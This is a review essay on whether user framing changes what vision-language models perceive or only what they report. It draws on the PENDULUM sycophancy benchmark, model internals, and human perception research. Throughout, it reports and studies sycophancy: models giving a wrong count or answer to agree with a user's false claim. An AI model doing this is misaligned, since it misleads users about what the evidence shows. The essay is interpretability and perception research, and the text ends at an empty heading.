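# Does User Framing Change What a Vision-Language Model Perceives or Only What It Reports?

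## How a vision-language model handles a picture and a user's claim

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and text as input and replies in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. The reply depends on the wording of the request as well as on the picture, and a misleading request can lead the model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. In *PENDULUM*, Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025) gave two models a photograph of three football players and asked how many players it showed. The models were Llama 3.2 11B, from Meta, and Janus-Pro 7B, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both answered three. When the user's message also hinted that there were two, both answered two.

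PENDULUM is a benchmark for comparing models, with 2,003 questions about 751 images. Each question comes in a neutral version, a version with a true hint and a version with a false one. For a picture of two bananas, the false hint reads "I see 4 bananas here." Rahman and colleagues use the term regressive sycophancy for the pattern in the football example, where the model answers the neutral question correctly but gives a wrong answer after the false hint. Since the photograph is the same in both runs, the hint must have caused the change, barring randomness in how the model picks its words. The hint may have changed what the model took from the photograph, or it may have changed only the number that the model gave.

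### From pixels to an answer

A vision-language model usually consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu et al., 2025) describes one of the two models in enough detail to follow the football photograph through it. Janus-Pro scales the photograph until its longer side measures 384 pixels and pads the shorter side with grey to make a square. The vision encoder, SigLIP, divides the square into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total, each 16 by 16 pixels. Its layers share information across patches and produce one vector (a list of numbers) for each patch, so the vector for a patch of one player's shirt can also reflect what surrounds it. But the number of players is a fact about the whole photograph, so some part of the model has to combine information from many patches to represent it.

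The connector, which other papers call an adapter, projector or merger, converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In Janus-Pro 7B it is a two-layer network that outputs vectors of 4,096 numbers each. These vectors are called visual tokens, because a token is the unit in which a language model handles text, usually a word or part of one. Janus-Pro joins the visual tokens and the question's tokens into one sequence. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model with the same three parts, but its connector compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. The model also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

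The language model processes the sequence in layers, 30 of them in Janus-Pro 7B. At every position it holds a vector, the hidden state, and each layer adds an update to it. The positions that hold words are the text positions. Information moves between positions through attention. Each position produces a query vector q, and every position that it may draw on offers a key k and a value v. The model scores the keys against the query, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of the values to the hidden state. In simplified form:

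aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d), and update = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. When a visual token has a large weight, much of the update comes from that part of the picture. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel; Janus-Pro 7B has 32 per layer. The causal mask limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. In most current models, the picture comes before the question (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026, *Encoded but Unused*), so the visual tokens receive no information from the user's words.

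Llama 3.2 11B instead keeps its visual vectors separate from the text sequence, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains. The visual vectors supply the keys and values for separate cross-attention layers, and the text positions supply the queries. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a design with one such layer after every fourth ordinary layer. The two models in the football example therefore combine picture and words differently but make the same mistake, which is some reason to doubt that the layout of the sequence alone explains it.

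The fusion layers are the middle layers of the language model, where text positions take in information from visual tokens. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard account. In the lower-to-middle layers, the question's positions take in the image as a whole, then the details relevant to the question. In the middle layers, the combined information moves to the last position. The depth and route vary, though. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, found that attention to visual tokens stayed low until the final layers of the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the question's words seem to carry little of the image information. Nearly all of it passes through the final token and the tokens that mark who is speaking, according to *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language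 Models* (2025). These studies traced the normal route and did not test how a user's false claim affects it.

The model produces its answer from the last position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, write the step as p(y) = softmax(Wh)ᵧ, where h is the hidden state at that position after the final layer and W has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. For the football photograph two rows matter most. If w₃ and w₂ are the rows for "three" and "two", then

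log [p(three) / p(two)] = (w₃ − w₂) · h

This quantity is positive with the neutral question and negative with the hint. Wherever the hint acts inside the model, it can affect the answer only through this one vector, so we cannot tell from the answer alone where the change began.

### Framing, sycophancy and prior conflict

User framing is anything in the user's words that can influence the answer while the picture stays the same. The plainest form is a false claim ("I see two players"), but it can also be an appeal to authority ("the coach counted two") or a leading question ("What are the two players wearing?"). *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the study of model internals closest to the football example, used leading requests, such as asking a model to describe four waterlilies when the picture showed three.

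Changing a question's format is also a kind of framing, and Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the word only in that sense in *Tinted Frames*. They asked the same questions in open, yes/no and multiple-choice form, and found that models got some questions wrong in the last two forms that they had answered correctly in the open form. A change of format asserts nothing about the picture, so these results may not carry over to cases where the user makes a false claim.

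Prior conflict is a clash between the picture and what the model learned in training, with no pressure from the user. The usual example is a blue banana. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed models pictures with colours altered in this way, and the models sometimes answered "yellow". The football photograph involves no comparable clash, since two players are no more normal than three. The model is pulled towards the wrong answer by its stored knowledge in the banana case and by a sentence in the prompt in the football case. Whether both work through the same mechanism is an open question. It matters because most studies of these models' internal workings have tested prior conflict or question format, and few have tested a user's false claim.

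Sycophancy means agreeing with what the user says or seems to want, against the evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define the factual kind more narrowly: a model endorses a claim that it would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to support it. Asking the model a neutral question shows whether it would otherwise recognise the claim as false. People may conform to win approval or avoid a quarrel, but the definition for models requires only a shift in the answer, not a motive. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, use "visual sycophancy" differently, for cases where a model registers that an image is blank but answers as if it had content, although their tests involve no user pressure.

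### Perceiving and reporting

As a working definition, a model perceives a fact about a picture if its internal states differ consistently between pictures where the fact holds and pictures where it does not. What a model reports is everything it outputs, including any reasoning it writes before the answer. The reasoning is included because either it or the answer can shift toward the user's claim without the other doing so. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) distinguishes these cases for models that reason in writing. Neither definition implies that the model experiences anything.

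For the football photograph, the question is whether the states that carry the number of players carry it less clearly after the hint, or carry a different number. This is hard to test because, after the hint, a text position may hold both the number from the photograph and the number from the user's sentence, and in the late layers it may also hold the number that the model is about to output. A measurement that finds "two" there may have detected only the number in the user's sentence.

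Finding "three" is not decisive either, because a model's state can encode a fact that plays no part in its answer. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) studied the errors that three models made on yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains, with no user pressure. For most of the errors, Zhang could read the right answer from the middle layers, but replacing a middle-layer state in a failed run with one from a successful run almost never corrected the answer. Zhang therefore declines to say that the model "knows" the answer its states encode.

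### Where the count could go wrong

The error of reporting two players instead of three could arise in the encoder, in the fusion layers or at the output decision. The encoder might fail to separate the players, say because one stands half behind another. It receives only pixels, so the hint cannot cause that failure, but a blurred encoding would let the hint influence the answer more. In the fusion layers, the text positions might draw on the wrong patches or take too little information from the right ones. At the output decision, the right count might reach the late layers and still score lower than the user's number. The correct answer to the neutral question is evidence against a pure encoder failure but does not rule one out, since a single right answer can be a lucky guess, and Janus-Pro answered only about half of the neutral questions in PENDULUM correctly.

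Hong and Quan divide the use of an image into similar stages and point out that problems at each stage need a different fix: retraining the encoder, improving how visual features enter the language model, or changing the training that shapes its answers. The three rival accounts of what a user's false claim does also each imply a different fix.

On the misreport account, the model encodes three players, keeps that count through the fusion layers, and outputs "two" because the user's claim overrides the count when the model chooses its answer. Training may cause this, since developers tune models towards replies that people like. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues defend a similar account for prior conflict. Their models encoded the banana's blue colour about as clearly when answering "yellow" as when answering "blue". Veikherman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ordinary mistakes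 over colour, material and shape. Neither group tested a model with a user's false claim. If the account also holds for such claims, a better encoder would help little, and developers should change how the model chooses its answer, for instance with training that stops rewarding agreement.

On the changed-processing account, the error occurs earlier, when the model gathers information from the image. The words "two players" might lead the text positions to gather evidence about only two of the three figures, so that the late layers never receive a count of three. The closest evidence is about question format. Fan and colleagues found that yes/no and multiple-choice wording drew less attention to the relevant object than open wording did, and that the difference emerged in the middle layers. If a false claim has the same kind of effect, retraining the output decision would not help, because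 the correct count would not be available at that stage. A fix would have to change how the model takes in visual information, by correcting its attention or by having it count before it reads the hint.

Both of these accounts assume that the model at some point has a definite count, which framing then overrides or replaces. On the no-settled-answer account, there is no such count. The photograph makes "three" more likely, the user's sentence makes "two" more likely, and the output depends on the balance. The best evidence for this account comes from text-only questions. Shapira and colleagues found that four recent language models followed false claims from experts and reference works as well as from users. The models also followed the user about equally often when told that only a private grader would see the answer. If they had been hiding their real answers to please the user, they should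 have followed the user less often in that condition.

Counting experiments also suggest that the effect of a user's claim is a matter of degree. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, as the number of objects grew, models assigned less probability to the true count and more often repeated an inflated number from the request. With two to four objects, they mostly did not repeat it. The football photograph may therefore show the less common outcome for such a simple picture, although the user's number there was too low rather than too high.

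A readable "three" in the middle layers fits the misreport account and the no-settled-answer account equally well. On the misreport account, "three" is the model's answer until something later in the network overrides it. If the model has no settled answer, "three" was only ever one of several influences on the output, and no technique can bring out a hidden answer. Developers would instead have to change how much an unsupported claim weighs against the picture. That weighting also affects whether the model accepts corrections it should accept. Shapira and colleagues found that measures against sycophancy also made models less likely to follow reliable sources. A user who says that there are two players because the third figure is the referee may well be right, and a model trained simply to keep answering "three" would get that photograph wrong.

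## What counts as a change in human perception

The problem with the football photograph also comes up when psychologists study people. Someone who puts on a heavy backpack and calls a hill steep may see it as steeper, or may see it as usual and describe it differently. In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children judged coins to be larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children judged them larger than rich children did. The finding launched a movement called the New Look, which held that needs and beliefs shape perception down to its lowest levels. The movement inspired about 300 experiments in the following decade, according to *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (Pylyshyn, 1999). Later researchers could repeat the coin result only when people judged the size from memory, and by the 1970s the excitement had faded.

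A second wave of such experiments began in the 1990s. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting that beliefs, wishes, moods or words affect what people see, and argued that none made a convincing case. The tests that came out of this dispute are useful for studying models because they require more than a changed answer as evidence of changed perception.

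### Before early vision and after it

Cognitive penetrability is the thesis that beliefs, desires or expectations can change perception itself, not only attention or judgement. Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, gave a more exact definition, under which a system is penetrable if a person's beliefs or goals can change what it computes in a way that makes sense given their content. Solving a crossword meets this condition because new information changes the solver's answers in a way that makes sense given that information. Fear can change vision by making people widen their eyes, which alters the light that enters them. This does not count as penetration because the change does not depend on what they are afraid of.

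Pylyshyn claims that early vision, a large part of vision, is impenetrable. Early vision turns the light that reaches the eyes into a description of surfaces and three-dimensional shapes. The most familiar evidence comes from illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with tails that point outwards looks longer than an equal line with tails that point inwards, even to someone who has measured both. Moving dots on a flat screen can likewise look like a solid object turning in space, even to viewers who know the screen is flat.

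Early vision can still interpret one part of a scene in light of another, and it works as if it assumed that points moving together usually belong to one rigid object. Pylyshyn treats these as constraints built into the visual system, which operate whatever the person believes about the scene. A similar distinction separates prior conflict from a user's false claim. What a vision-language model learned about bananas in training is built into its weights, somewhat as the rigidity assumption is built into early vision. The user's claim arrives with the picture and can differ every time, so it is closer to a belief.

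On Pylyshyn's account, beliefs can influence seeing at only two points. Before early vision begins, a person can direct attention to a place or a feature. After early vision finishes, the person recognises, classifies and decides. He excludes both influences from the definition, for different reasons.

Attention selects what early vision works on. Suppose someone hears that the football photograph shows two players, looks only at the two in front and misses the third. The claim explains where the person looked but not how early vision handled the light from that spot. A flash that drew the person's eyes to the same two players would have led to the same mistake. Firestone and Scholl compare such cases to turning off the lights, which makes a room look dark whether someone does it on purpose or by accident. People can attend to a location, a colour, a direction of motion or a band of sound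 frequencies, but Pylyshyn doubts that they can tune early vision to a category such as food or danger, because no single physical property distinguishes it.

Judgement falls outside the definition because it can draw on everything a person knows. In Pylyshyn's example, recognising a woman as Ms Jones requires working out her shape from the light and also judging that she is Ms Jones. Knowing where Ms Jones is today can properly affect that judgement. The same is true of deciding that the third figure in the football photograph is the referee, whereas determining whether there are three figures is much closer to early vision.

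One objection to the argument in *Is vision continuous with cognition?* is that it covers too little of perception. A reply published with it, *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), pointed out that early vision is at best one component of perception, and not the one that most knowledge-based theories are about. Firestone and Scholl avoid this objection by making a stronger claim. They count both visual processing and the resulting conscious experience as perception, and they hold that cognition directly affects neither.

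### Six pitfalls

Firestone and Scholl trace the reported effects to six pitfalls. For each one, they describe experiments showing that it explained a published result.

Researchers follow an overly confirmatory strategy when they look for an effect where their theory predicts one but never check that it disappears where the theory says it should. The test for this problem is named after the painter El Greco, whose human figures are oddly elongated. Severe astigmatism would not explain the elongation, though some people once thought it did. A painter who saw everything stretched would also have seen his canvas stretched. The two distortions would have cancelled out, because a painted figure would have matched the sitter in his eyes only if it had the sitter's real proportions.

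Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that people rate a room as darker after recalling an unethical deed. The original experiment used a numerical scale, and they replaced the numbers with a row of grey patches. If guilt makes everything look 10% darker, a room with a brightness of 100 looks like 90, but a patch with a brightness of 100 looks like 90 too and still matches the room. In general, if the distortion multiplies every brightness by k, the person chooses the patch P that satisfies

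k · P = k · R

where R is the brightness of the room. The k drops out, so people should choose the same patch with or without the guilt. In fact they chose a darker patch after recalling an unethical deed, just as they had chosen a lower number. A general darkening of vision cannot have produced that result. The same thing happened with a report that a doorway-like gap looks narrower to people who hold a wide rod across their bodies. People still gave narrower estimates when they responded by having an experimenter set a second gap, which should have looked narrower as well.

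An advantage of the El Greco test is that it refutes a perceptual account with a positive result, whereas a failure to find an effect might only mean that the experiment had too few participants. But the test works only if the supposed distortion would affect the comparison item as much as the thing being judged. If guilt darkened rooms but not paper patches, the choice of patch would still shift. A version of the test for models therefore needs framing that covers both pictures.

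Confusing perception with judgement is the pitfall closest to the misreport account of the football error. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. Woods and colleagues repeated the experiment, asking some people how far away the target visually appeared and others how far away they felt it was, taking all nonvisual factors into account. The heavy ball raised the estimates only in the second group. These people may have sincerely believed that the target was farther away without seeing it any differently.

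Demand and response bias occurs when people adjust their answers to what they think the experimenter wants. People wearing heavy backpacks had given higher estimates of how steep a hill was. Durgin and colleagues gave some wearers an innocent reason for the backpack, that it held equipment for monitoring them during the climb, and the effect disappeared in that group. When asked afterwards what they thought the experiment was about, many participants stated the hypothesis, and only those people had shown the effect. This bias is the nearest human counterpart to sycophancy. The private grader in Shapira and colleagues' experiment was a comparable test for language models, but it hardly changed how often the models agreed with the user.

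Low-level differences are physical differences between the pictures being compared. Levin and Banaji found that a Black face looked darker than a White face even when the two photographs had the same average brightness. Firestone and Scholl blurred the photographs until most viewers said that the faces had the same race. Even these viewers judged the blurred Black face to be darker, so patterns of light and shade were enough to produce the difference. A study of user framing can avoid low-level differences because the picture stays the same while the words change, but a study of prior conflict that compares blue bananas with yellow ones has to account for them.

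Attention explains why golfers who had putted well judged the hole to be larger. The effect disappeared when experimenters hid the hole at the moment of the stroke or drew attention away from it with the moving blades of a windmill. Firestone and Scholl admit that the attention pitfall has less experimental support than the others. They limit it to what they call peripheral attention, which only changes the place, object or feature a person focuses on, and grant that other kinds of attention may interact with perception more deeply.

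The last pitfall is mistaking an effect of memory for a change in perception. People identified words flashed for about a twentieth of a second more accurately when the words had to do with morality. This seemed to show that moral words are easier to see, but words such as "illegal", "justice" and "jail" are also related to one another, so reading one makes the next easier to retrieve from memory. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words for clothing, such as "robe" and "slippers", and found the same kind of advantage. A user's claim could work the same way. The word "dog" brings dogs to mind before a person has looked at anything, which makes a vague shape easier to recognise as a dog.

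These experiments show that a changed report often has a more ordinary explanation than a change in perception, though cognition may still sometimes affect perception. Researchers should rule out the ordinary explanation before concluding that perception changed.

### Replies

Gary Lupyan, a psychologist whose experiments were among those criticised, called this way of arguing the "It's just X" fallacy. Calling an effect "just attention" or "just memory" explains it away only if attention and memory are separate from perception, which is the point in dispute. In one of his experiments, people found an odd symbol among its mirror images faster if they had been thinking of the two shapes as a 2 and a 5. When Klemfuss and colleagues kept a picture of the target on the screen during the search, so that nobody had to remember it, the advantage disappeared. Firestone and Scholl take this to settle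 that the effect was one of memory, not perception. Someone who thinks that stored knowledge takes part in ordinary seeing can accept the result without drawing that conclusion.

In another experiment, Lupyan and Ward showed a picture to one eye and suppressed it from awareness by flashing patterns into the other. Hearing the word "kangaroo" made people better at detecting a hidden kangaroo. Firestone and Scholl reply that the word may have helped people recognise faint traces they would have seen anyway.

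Predictive-processing theories give Lupyan's view a mechanism. According to these theories, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. Higher levels send predictions down, lower levels send back the errors, and the percept is the estimate that accounts for both. In the simplest case the estimate is a weighted average,

percept = w · prediction + (1 − w) · evidence

where the weight w grows as the prediction becomes more reliable relative to the evidence. Expectation then enters into every percept and matters most when the picture is poor. The no-settled-answer account of the football error has much the same form.

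The theory has to explain why people still see an illusion after learning that it is one. If beliefs feed into perception, measuring the Müller-Lyer lines ought to make them look equal. The theory's defenders answer that a belief about measurements is too abstract to yield a precise prediction at the level where the visual system works out length. That may be right, but it means that some beliefs do not affect what people see. Anatomy does not decide the question either. Everyone agrees that nerve pathways run from higher brain areas to visual ones, but Firestone and Scholl point out that the visual areas also serve imagery, recall and the processing of rewards, so a signal that arrives there need not affect perception. In a reply titled *Perception, As You Make It*, Vinson, Abney and colleagues (2017), including the predictive-processing theorist Karl Friston, object that Firestone and Scholl's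 approach treats vision as though it could be studied apart from its context.

The philosopher Fiona Macpherson bases a different argument on remembered colour, the human counterpart of prior conflict. In a 1965 experiment, Delk and Fillenbaum cut shapes out of the same orange-red card, some of them shapes of things that are usually red, such as hearts and lips. Participants had the background adjusted until the shape no longer stood out from it, and they asked for a redder background behind the hearts and lips. Macpherson argues that judgement cannot easily explain this, because the two colours lay side by side and a person who saw the background as redder than the heart should have noticed the mismatch. She suggests that the belief that hearts are red produces mental imagery, which then blends with the visual experience. The El Greco objection does not apply here either, because the background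 is not heart-shaped, so knowledge about hearts should not change how it looks.

Later experiments reported that a greyscale picture of a banana looks more than 20% yellow. Firestone and Scholl reply that an effect that large should be obvious to anyone, and they predict that readers who look at such a picture will see plain grey. In 2019 Valenti and Firestone tested this by asking people to pick the odd colour out of three objects, in displays where a yellow tinge on the banana would have changed which object looked odd. People chose by the actual colours. This is strong evidence against a large effect on appearance, though the test could have missed a small one.

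Some critics agree that attention causes many of these effects but deny that this makes them unimportant. Egeth (1999), in *The cognitive impenetrability of visual perception*, noted that research had come to give spatial attention a special role in determining what people perceive. Experiments have since found that objects look clearer, more detailed and larger when people attend to them. The philosopher Wayne Wu goes further and argues that when an intention guides attention, the intention changes the visual computation in a way that fits its content, as Pylyshyn's definition requires. The disagreement is over whether attention only selects the input or also helps compute the result. When people look at a drawing of a transparent cube, which of two orientations they see depends on the corner they attend to, so they can see a different three-dimensional shape without any change to the drawing.

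The changed-processing account predicts that user framing affects a model's attention, so leaving attention out would discard relevant evidence. It makes sense to record any such effect as a separate finding, whether or not anyone calls it a change in perception.

Work from the 2020s has tended to treat what distinguishes perception from thought and whether one influences the other as separate questions. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), the philosopher Ned Block argues that perception differs from thought in the format of its representations, which resemble pictures more than sentences. On that view, the two could be distinct kinds of process even if thought sometimes influenced perception.

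### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity (d′), which is how well an observer tells two cases apart, from the criterion (c), which is how ready the observer is to say yes. A simple accuracy score mixes the two. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes the standard model, in which each case produces internal evidence that varies at random from one occasion to the next. Observers say yes when the evidence exceeds a cut-off, which they can set high or low.

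Suppose that a person sees a series of briefly flashed photographs, half of them with a dog, and says after each whether it contained one. With a neutral question, the person says yes to 85% of the photographs with a dog and to 15% of those without. The first figure is the hit rate H and the second is the false-alarm rate F. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F), and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Since z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.15) is −1.04, d′ is 2.07 and c is 0. The average photograph with a dog produces about two standard deviations more evidence than the average photograph without one, and the cut-off lies midway between the two averages.

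Now someone says "there is a dog" before every photograph. The hit rate rises to 0.95, but the false-alarm rate rises to 0.36. The z-values are 1.64 and −0.36, so d′ is 2.00 and c is −0.64. The negative c means the person has become more willing to say yes. The table adds a third, invented case, in which the claim only makes the evidence harder to read.

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | d′ | c |
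|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.85 | 0.15 | 85% | 2.07 | 0 |
| After "there is a dog" | 0.95 | 0.36 | 79.5% | 2.00 | −0.64 |
| If the claim only blurred the evidence | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% | 1.35 | 0 |

Accuracy falls in both of the lower rows, but for different reasons. After "there is a dog", the person can tell the photographs apart almost as well as before but applies a laxer standard. In the last row, the standard is unchanged but the photographs are harder to tell apart. An experiment that included only photographs with dogs would have recorded only an improvement from 85% to 95%. Wixted warns that researchers still often test only one of the two cases.

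A change in c can come from perception as well as from judgement, as Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated ten observers who judged whether lines of 5 or 7 centimetres were long or short. The lines had the tails of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which the simulation treated as a purely perceptual effect that made a line look 13% longer or shorter. The observers always called a line long if it looked longer than 6 centimetres. The illusion changed c but not d′. When the researchers instead left the apparent lengths unchanged and moved the cut-off, they obtained similar values of both measures.

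This is because c depends on where the cut-off lies relative to the two bell curves, so moving both curves has the same effect as moving the cut-off. In the dog example, the cut-off under the neutral question lies 1.04 standard deviations above the average for photographs without a dog. Suppose the claim leaves the cut-off there but makes every photograph look 0.65 standard deviations more dog-like. The hit rate becomes 0.95 and the false-alarm rate 0.35, practically the same as the rates in the table. From the person's answers alone, no one could tell whether the claim had relaxed the person's standard or made the photographs look more dog-like.

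Witt and colleagues allow one exception. If the alternative to the signal is nothing, as when a listener has to detect a faint tone, an illusion can affect only the trials with a signal. The illusion then changes d′, and a change in c reflects the decision. The dog photographs fall outside this exception because a photograph without a dog still shows something, perhaps a cat or a bush, that a suggestion might make look like a dog. Nearly every question people ask about pictures falls outside it for the same reason.

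A change in d′ does not prove a change in perception either. Using d′, Biederman and colleagues found that people detect an object better when it fits the scene, such as a toaster in a kitchen rather than in a street, and concluded that meaning helps vision at an early stage. But they used one false-alarm rate for both kinds of scene. According to Pylyshyn, Hollingworth and Henderson found that people demand more evidence before they report an object that does not belong. When the two researchers calculated a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of scene, the difference in sensitivity disappeared and only the difference in criterion remained. Pylyshyn also doubts d′ more generally because it depends on which errors the experiment allows people to make. An error that is not among the permitted answers never enters the false-alarm rate.

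A good design can avoid part of the problem. Arthur Samuel studied an illusion in which listeners hear a complete word although a burst of noise has replaced one of its sounds. He asked them whether the noise had replaced the sound or had only been added to it. If the sentence leads the auditory system to restore the missing sound, the two versions should sound alike and d′ should fall when the word is predictable. But d′ did not fall, and listeners were only more inclined to call a predictable word intact. The experiment could test the perceptual account because Samuel chose two stimuli that the illusion, if it were perceptual, would have made hard to tell apart.

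Forced choice is another common remedy. The experimenter shows two photographs together and asks which one contains the dog, so a general readiness to say yes doesn't favor either answer. Wixted recommends the method to researchers who want to avoid disputes about measurement. But it can miss a change in perception. If the claim makes both photographs look more dog-like by the same amount, the choice between them stays the same, just as El Greco's distortions would have cancelled out. *Who's afraid of response bias?*, on the study of consciousness, argues that a fixation on avoiding criterion effects can mislead researchers. The shift that a bias-free measure removes may contain part of what they want to know.

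### People under social pressure

Conformity experiments are the human studies closest to a user making a false claim, because in them other people say something untrue about what the participant can plainly see. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who answered alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. The others each sat in a group of Asch's assistants, who all named the same wrong line on most trials. These participants went along with the group on about a third of those trials, and about three quarters of them did so at least once.

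Asch interviewed the participants afterwards, and very few said that they had come to see the lines as the group described them. Most of those who yielded had concluded that the group must be right and their own eyes wrong, and some had known the right answer but had not wanted to stand out. When participants could write their answers in private, they conformed much less. This suggests that most of the conformity came from judgement and demand, at least with lines that were easy to compare. People do not always know why they answered as they did, though, so interviews cannot rule out a change in perception.

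In 2005, Gregory Berns and colleagues used brain imaging to look for a change in perception. Participants in a scanner judged whether two three-dimensional shapes were the same shape in different orientations, after seeing answers from other people or from computers. On their own, they were wrong on about 14% of trials. When the other people all gave the same wrong answer, participants agreed with it 41% of the time. When participants conformed, activity differed in the occipital and parietal areas at the back of the brain, which people use for vision and for mentally rotating shapes. When they went against the group, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was more active.

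The researchers took this as biological evidence that conformity involves perception, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The task required people to imagine a shape turning, and visual areas are involved in imagining as well as seeing. A participant who trusted the group and put less effort into the rotation would also show altered activity there. The scans showed where activity differed between conforming and independent answers, but not what those areas represented or whether the difference caused the answer.

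Markus Germar and colleagues (2014) approached the question through the timing of people's answers. They used the diffusion model, which treats a quick choice between two options as a gradual build-up of evidence. The evidence starts at a point s between two boundaries, one at 0 for the wrong answer and one at b for the right one. It drifts towards the right answer at an average rate v, with random noise on the way, and the person answers when it reaches a boundary. With the noise set to one unit, the probability of a right answer is

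P(right) = (1 − e^(−2vs)) / (1 − e^(−2vb))

Social pressure could move the starting point towards the group's answer before the person has taken in any evidence, which would be a matter of judgement. It could also change the rate v, which would mean that the person takes in the evidence differently. With b = 2, s = 1, v = 0.5 and a starting point midway between the boundaries, the person is right 73% of the time. Moving the starting point to 0.6 lowers this to 52%, and so does cutting the rate to 0.04 instead. Response times distinguish the two changes. Wrong answers are faster than right ones on average when the starting point is close to the wrong boundary, but both take equally long when it is in the middle.

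In two experiments, Germar and colleagues found consistent evidence that other people's opinions changed the uptake of sensory information. In a later study, they also recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that social influence increased an early brain response associated with attention to the stimulus. Participants also seemed to process the stimulus more carefully. The uptake of information favoured the group's answer even when participants went on to reject it.

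These are the best human results for the view that a false claim changes more than the report, but they leave two interpretations open. The early brain response suggests that people directed their attention to whatever supported the group, and Pylyshyn would place that before perception. Like c, the rate v can change for more than one reason. It measures net evidence for one answer, so it would also change if people began to count ambiguous evidence in the group's favour. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft's outline of a project that Germar led from 2018 to 2023, *Social Influence and Perceptual Decision Making*, describes the mechanism behind Asch's results as still unclear. *Social influence and social identity* (2024) asks whether people follow their own group more than outsiders because their decision criteria change or because their perception does.

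### Four questions for any piece of evidence

The disputes over human vision suggest four questions to ask when someone reports that words changed what a person or a model perceived.

1. Does the effect reach the representation? A changed answer is not enough, as the backpack experiment shows. With people, researchers have to infer the representation from matches, reaction times or brain activity. With a model they can record the hidden states directly, but they still have to show that a state stands for what is in the picture and not for the words of the claim.

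2. Does the effect survive a measure free of response bias? The experiment needs pictures in which the claim is true as well as pictures in which it is false, so that d′ and c can be calculated separately. If only c moves, the result is compatible with a laxer standard and with a perceptual shift that affects all the pictures alike.

3. Does the effect work through attention? Researchers can test this by drawing attention away from the object, as in the golf experiments, or by moving attention without making any claim. If the effect depends on attention, the claim has changed which evidence the observer takes in. That rules out a pure misreport, though people will disagree about whether to call it perception.

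4. Does the observer use the altered state to produce the answer? Germar and colleagues found biased processing in people who nevertheless answered against the group, so a change can be real and fail to decide the outcome. To show that it does decide the outcome, an experimenter has to alter the state and see whether the answer follows, which is rarely possible in a human brain and routine in a model whose weights are public.

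## Which parts of the model the user's words can reach

A false hint can change what a model extracts from a photograph only by affecting the states that carry the photograph's content. In most current models, the causal mask prevents a hint that comes after the photograph from affecting the visual tokens, regardless of the hint's wording or the model's training.

### Why later words leave the visual tokens unchanged

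Suppose the photograph occupies the first n positions in the sequence and the user's message begins at position n + 1. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Understanding*, write the causal mask as a number Mᵢⱼ. The model adds it to the score between positions i and j before it turns the scores into weights:

Mᵢⱼ = 0 if j ≤ i, and Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if j > i

Each weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, and the exponential of −∞ is zero, so no position receives anything from a later one. The other operations in a layer work on each position separately. If hᵢ(l) is the hidden state at position i after layer l, then

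hᵢ(l + 1) = F(h₁(l), …, hᵢ(l))

where F is whatever function the layer has learned.

Two runs on the football photograph, one with a neutral question and one with the hint that there are two players, start with the same visual tokens, because the encoder and the connector receive only the photograph. The first layer computes each new visual state from visual states alone, so its outputs at those positions are also the same in both runs. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, because each takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In Janus-Pro 7B, if the hint follows the picture, all 576 visual tokens have the same hidden states in both runs through all 30 layers, apart from rounding errors.

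The proof assumes that every layer uses the mask and that neither the encoder nor the connector receives any text. It also assumes that everything before the picture is the same in both runs. That usually includes a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The proof still holds for Qwen3-VL, which uses extra encoder features in its early layers, because those features also come from the photograph alone. It also holds for Gemma 3, an open model from Google, because its image patches can draw on one another in both directions but not on later text.

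Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction on Qwen3-VL-8B in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*. They showed the model a picture of a living room where a television shows football and a cat lies asleep, followed by a question about either the sport or the cat. The visual tokens from the two versions had a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

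### What a probe on the visual tokens can show

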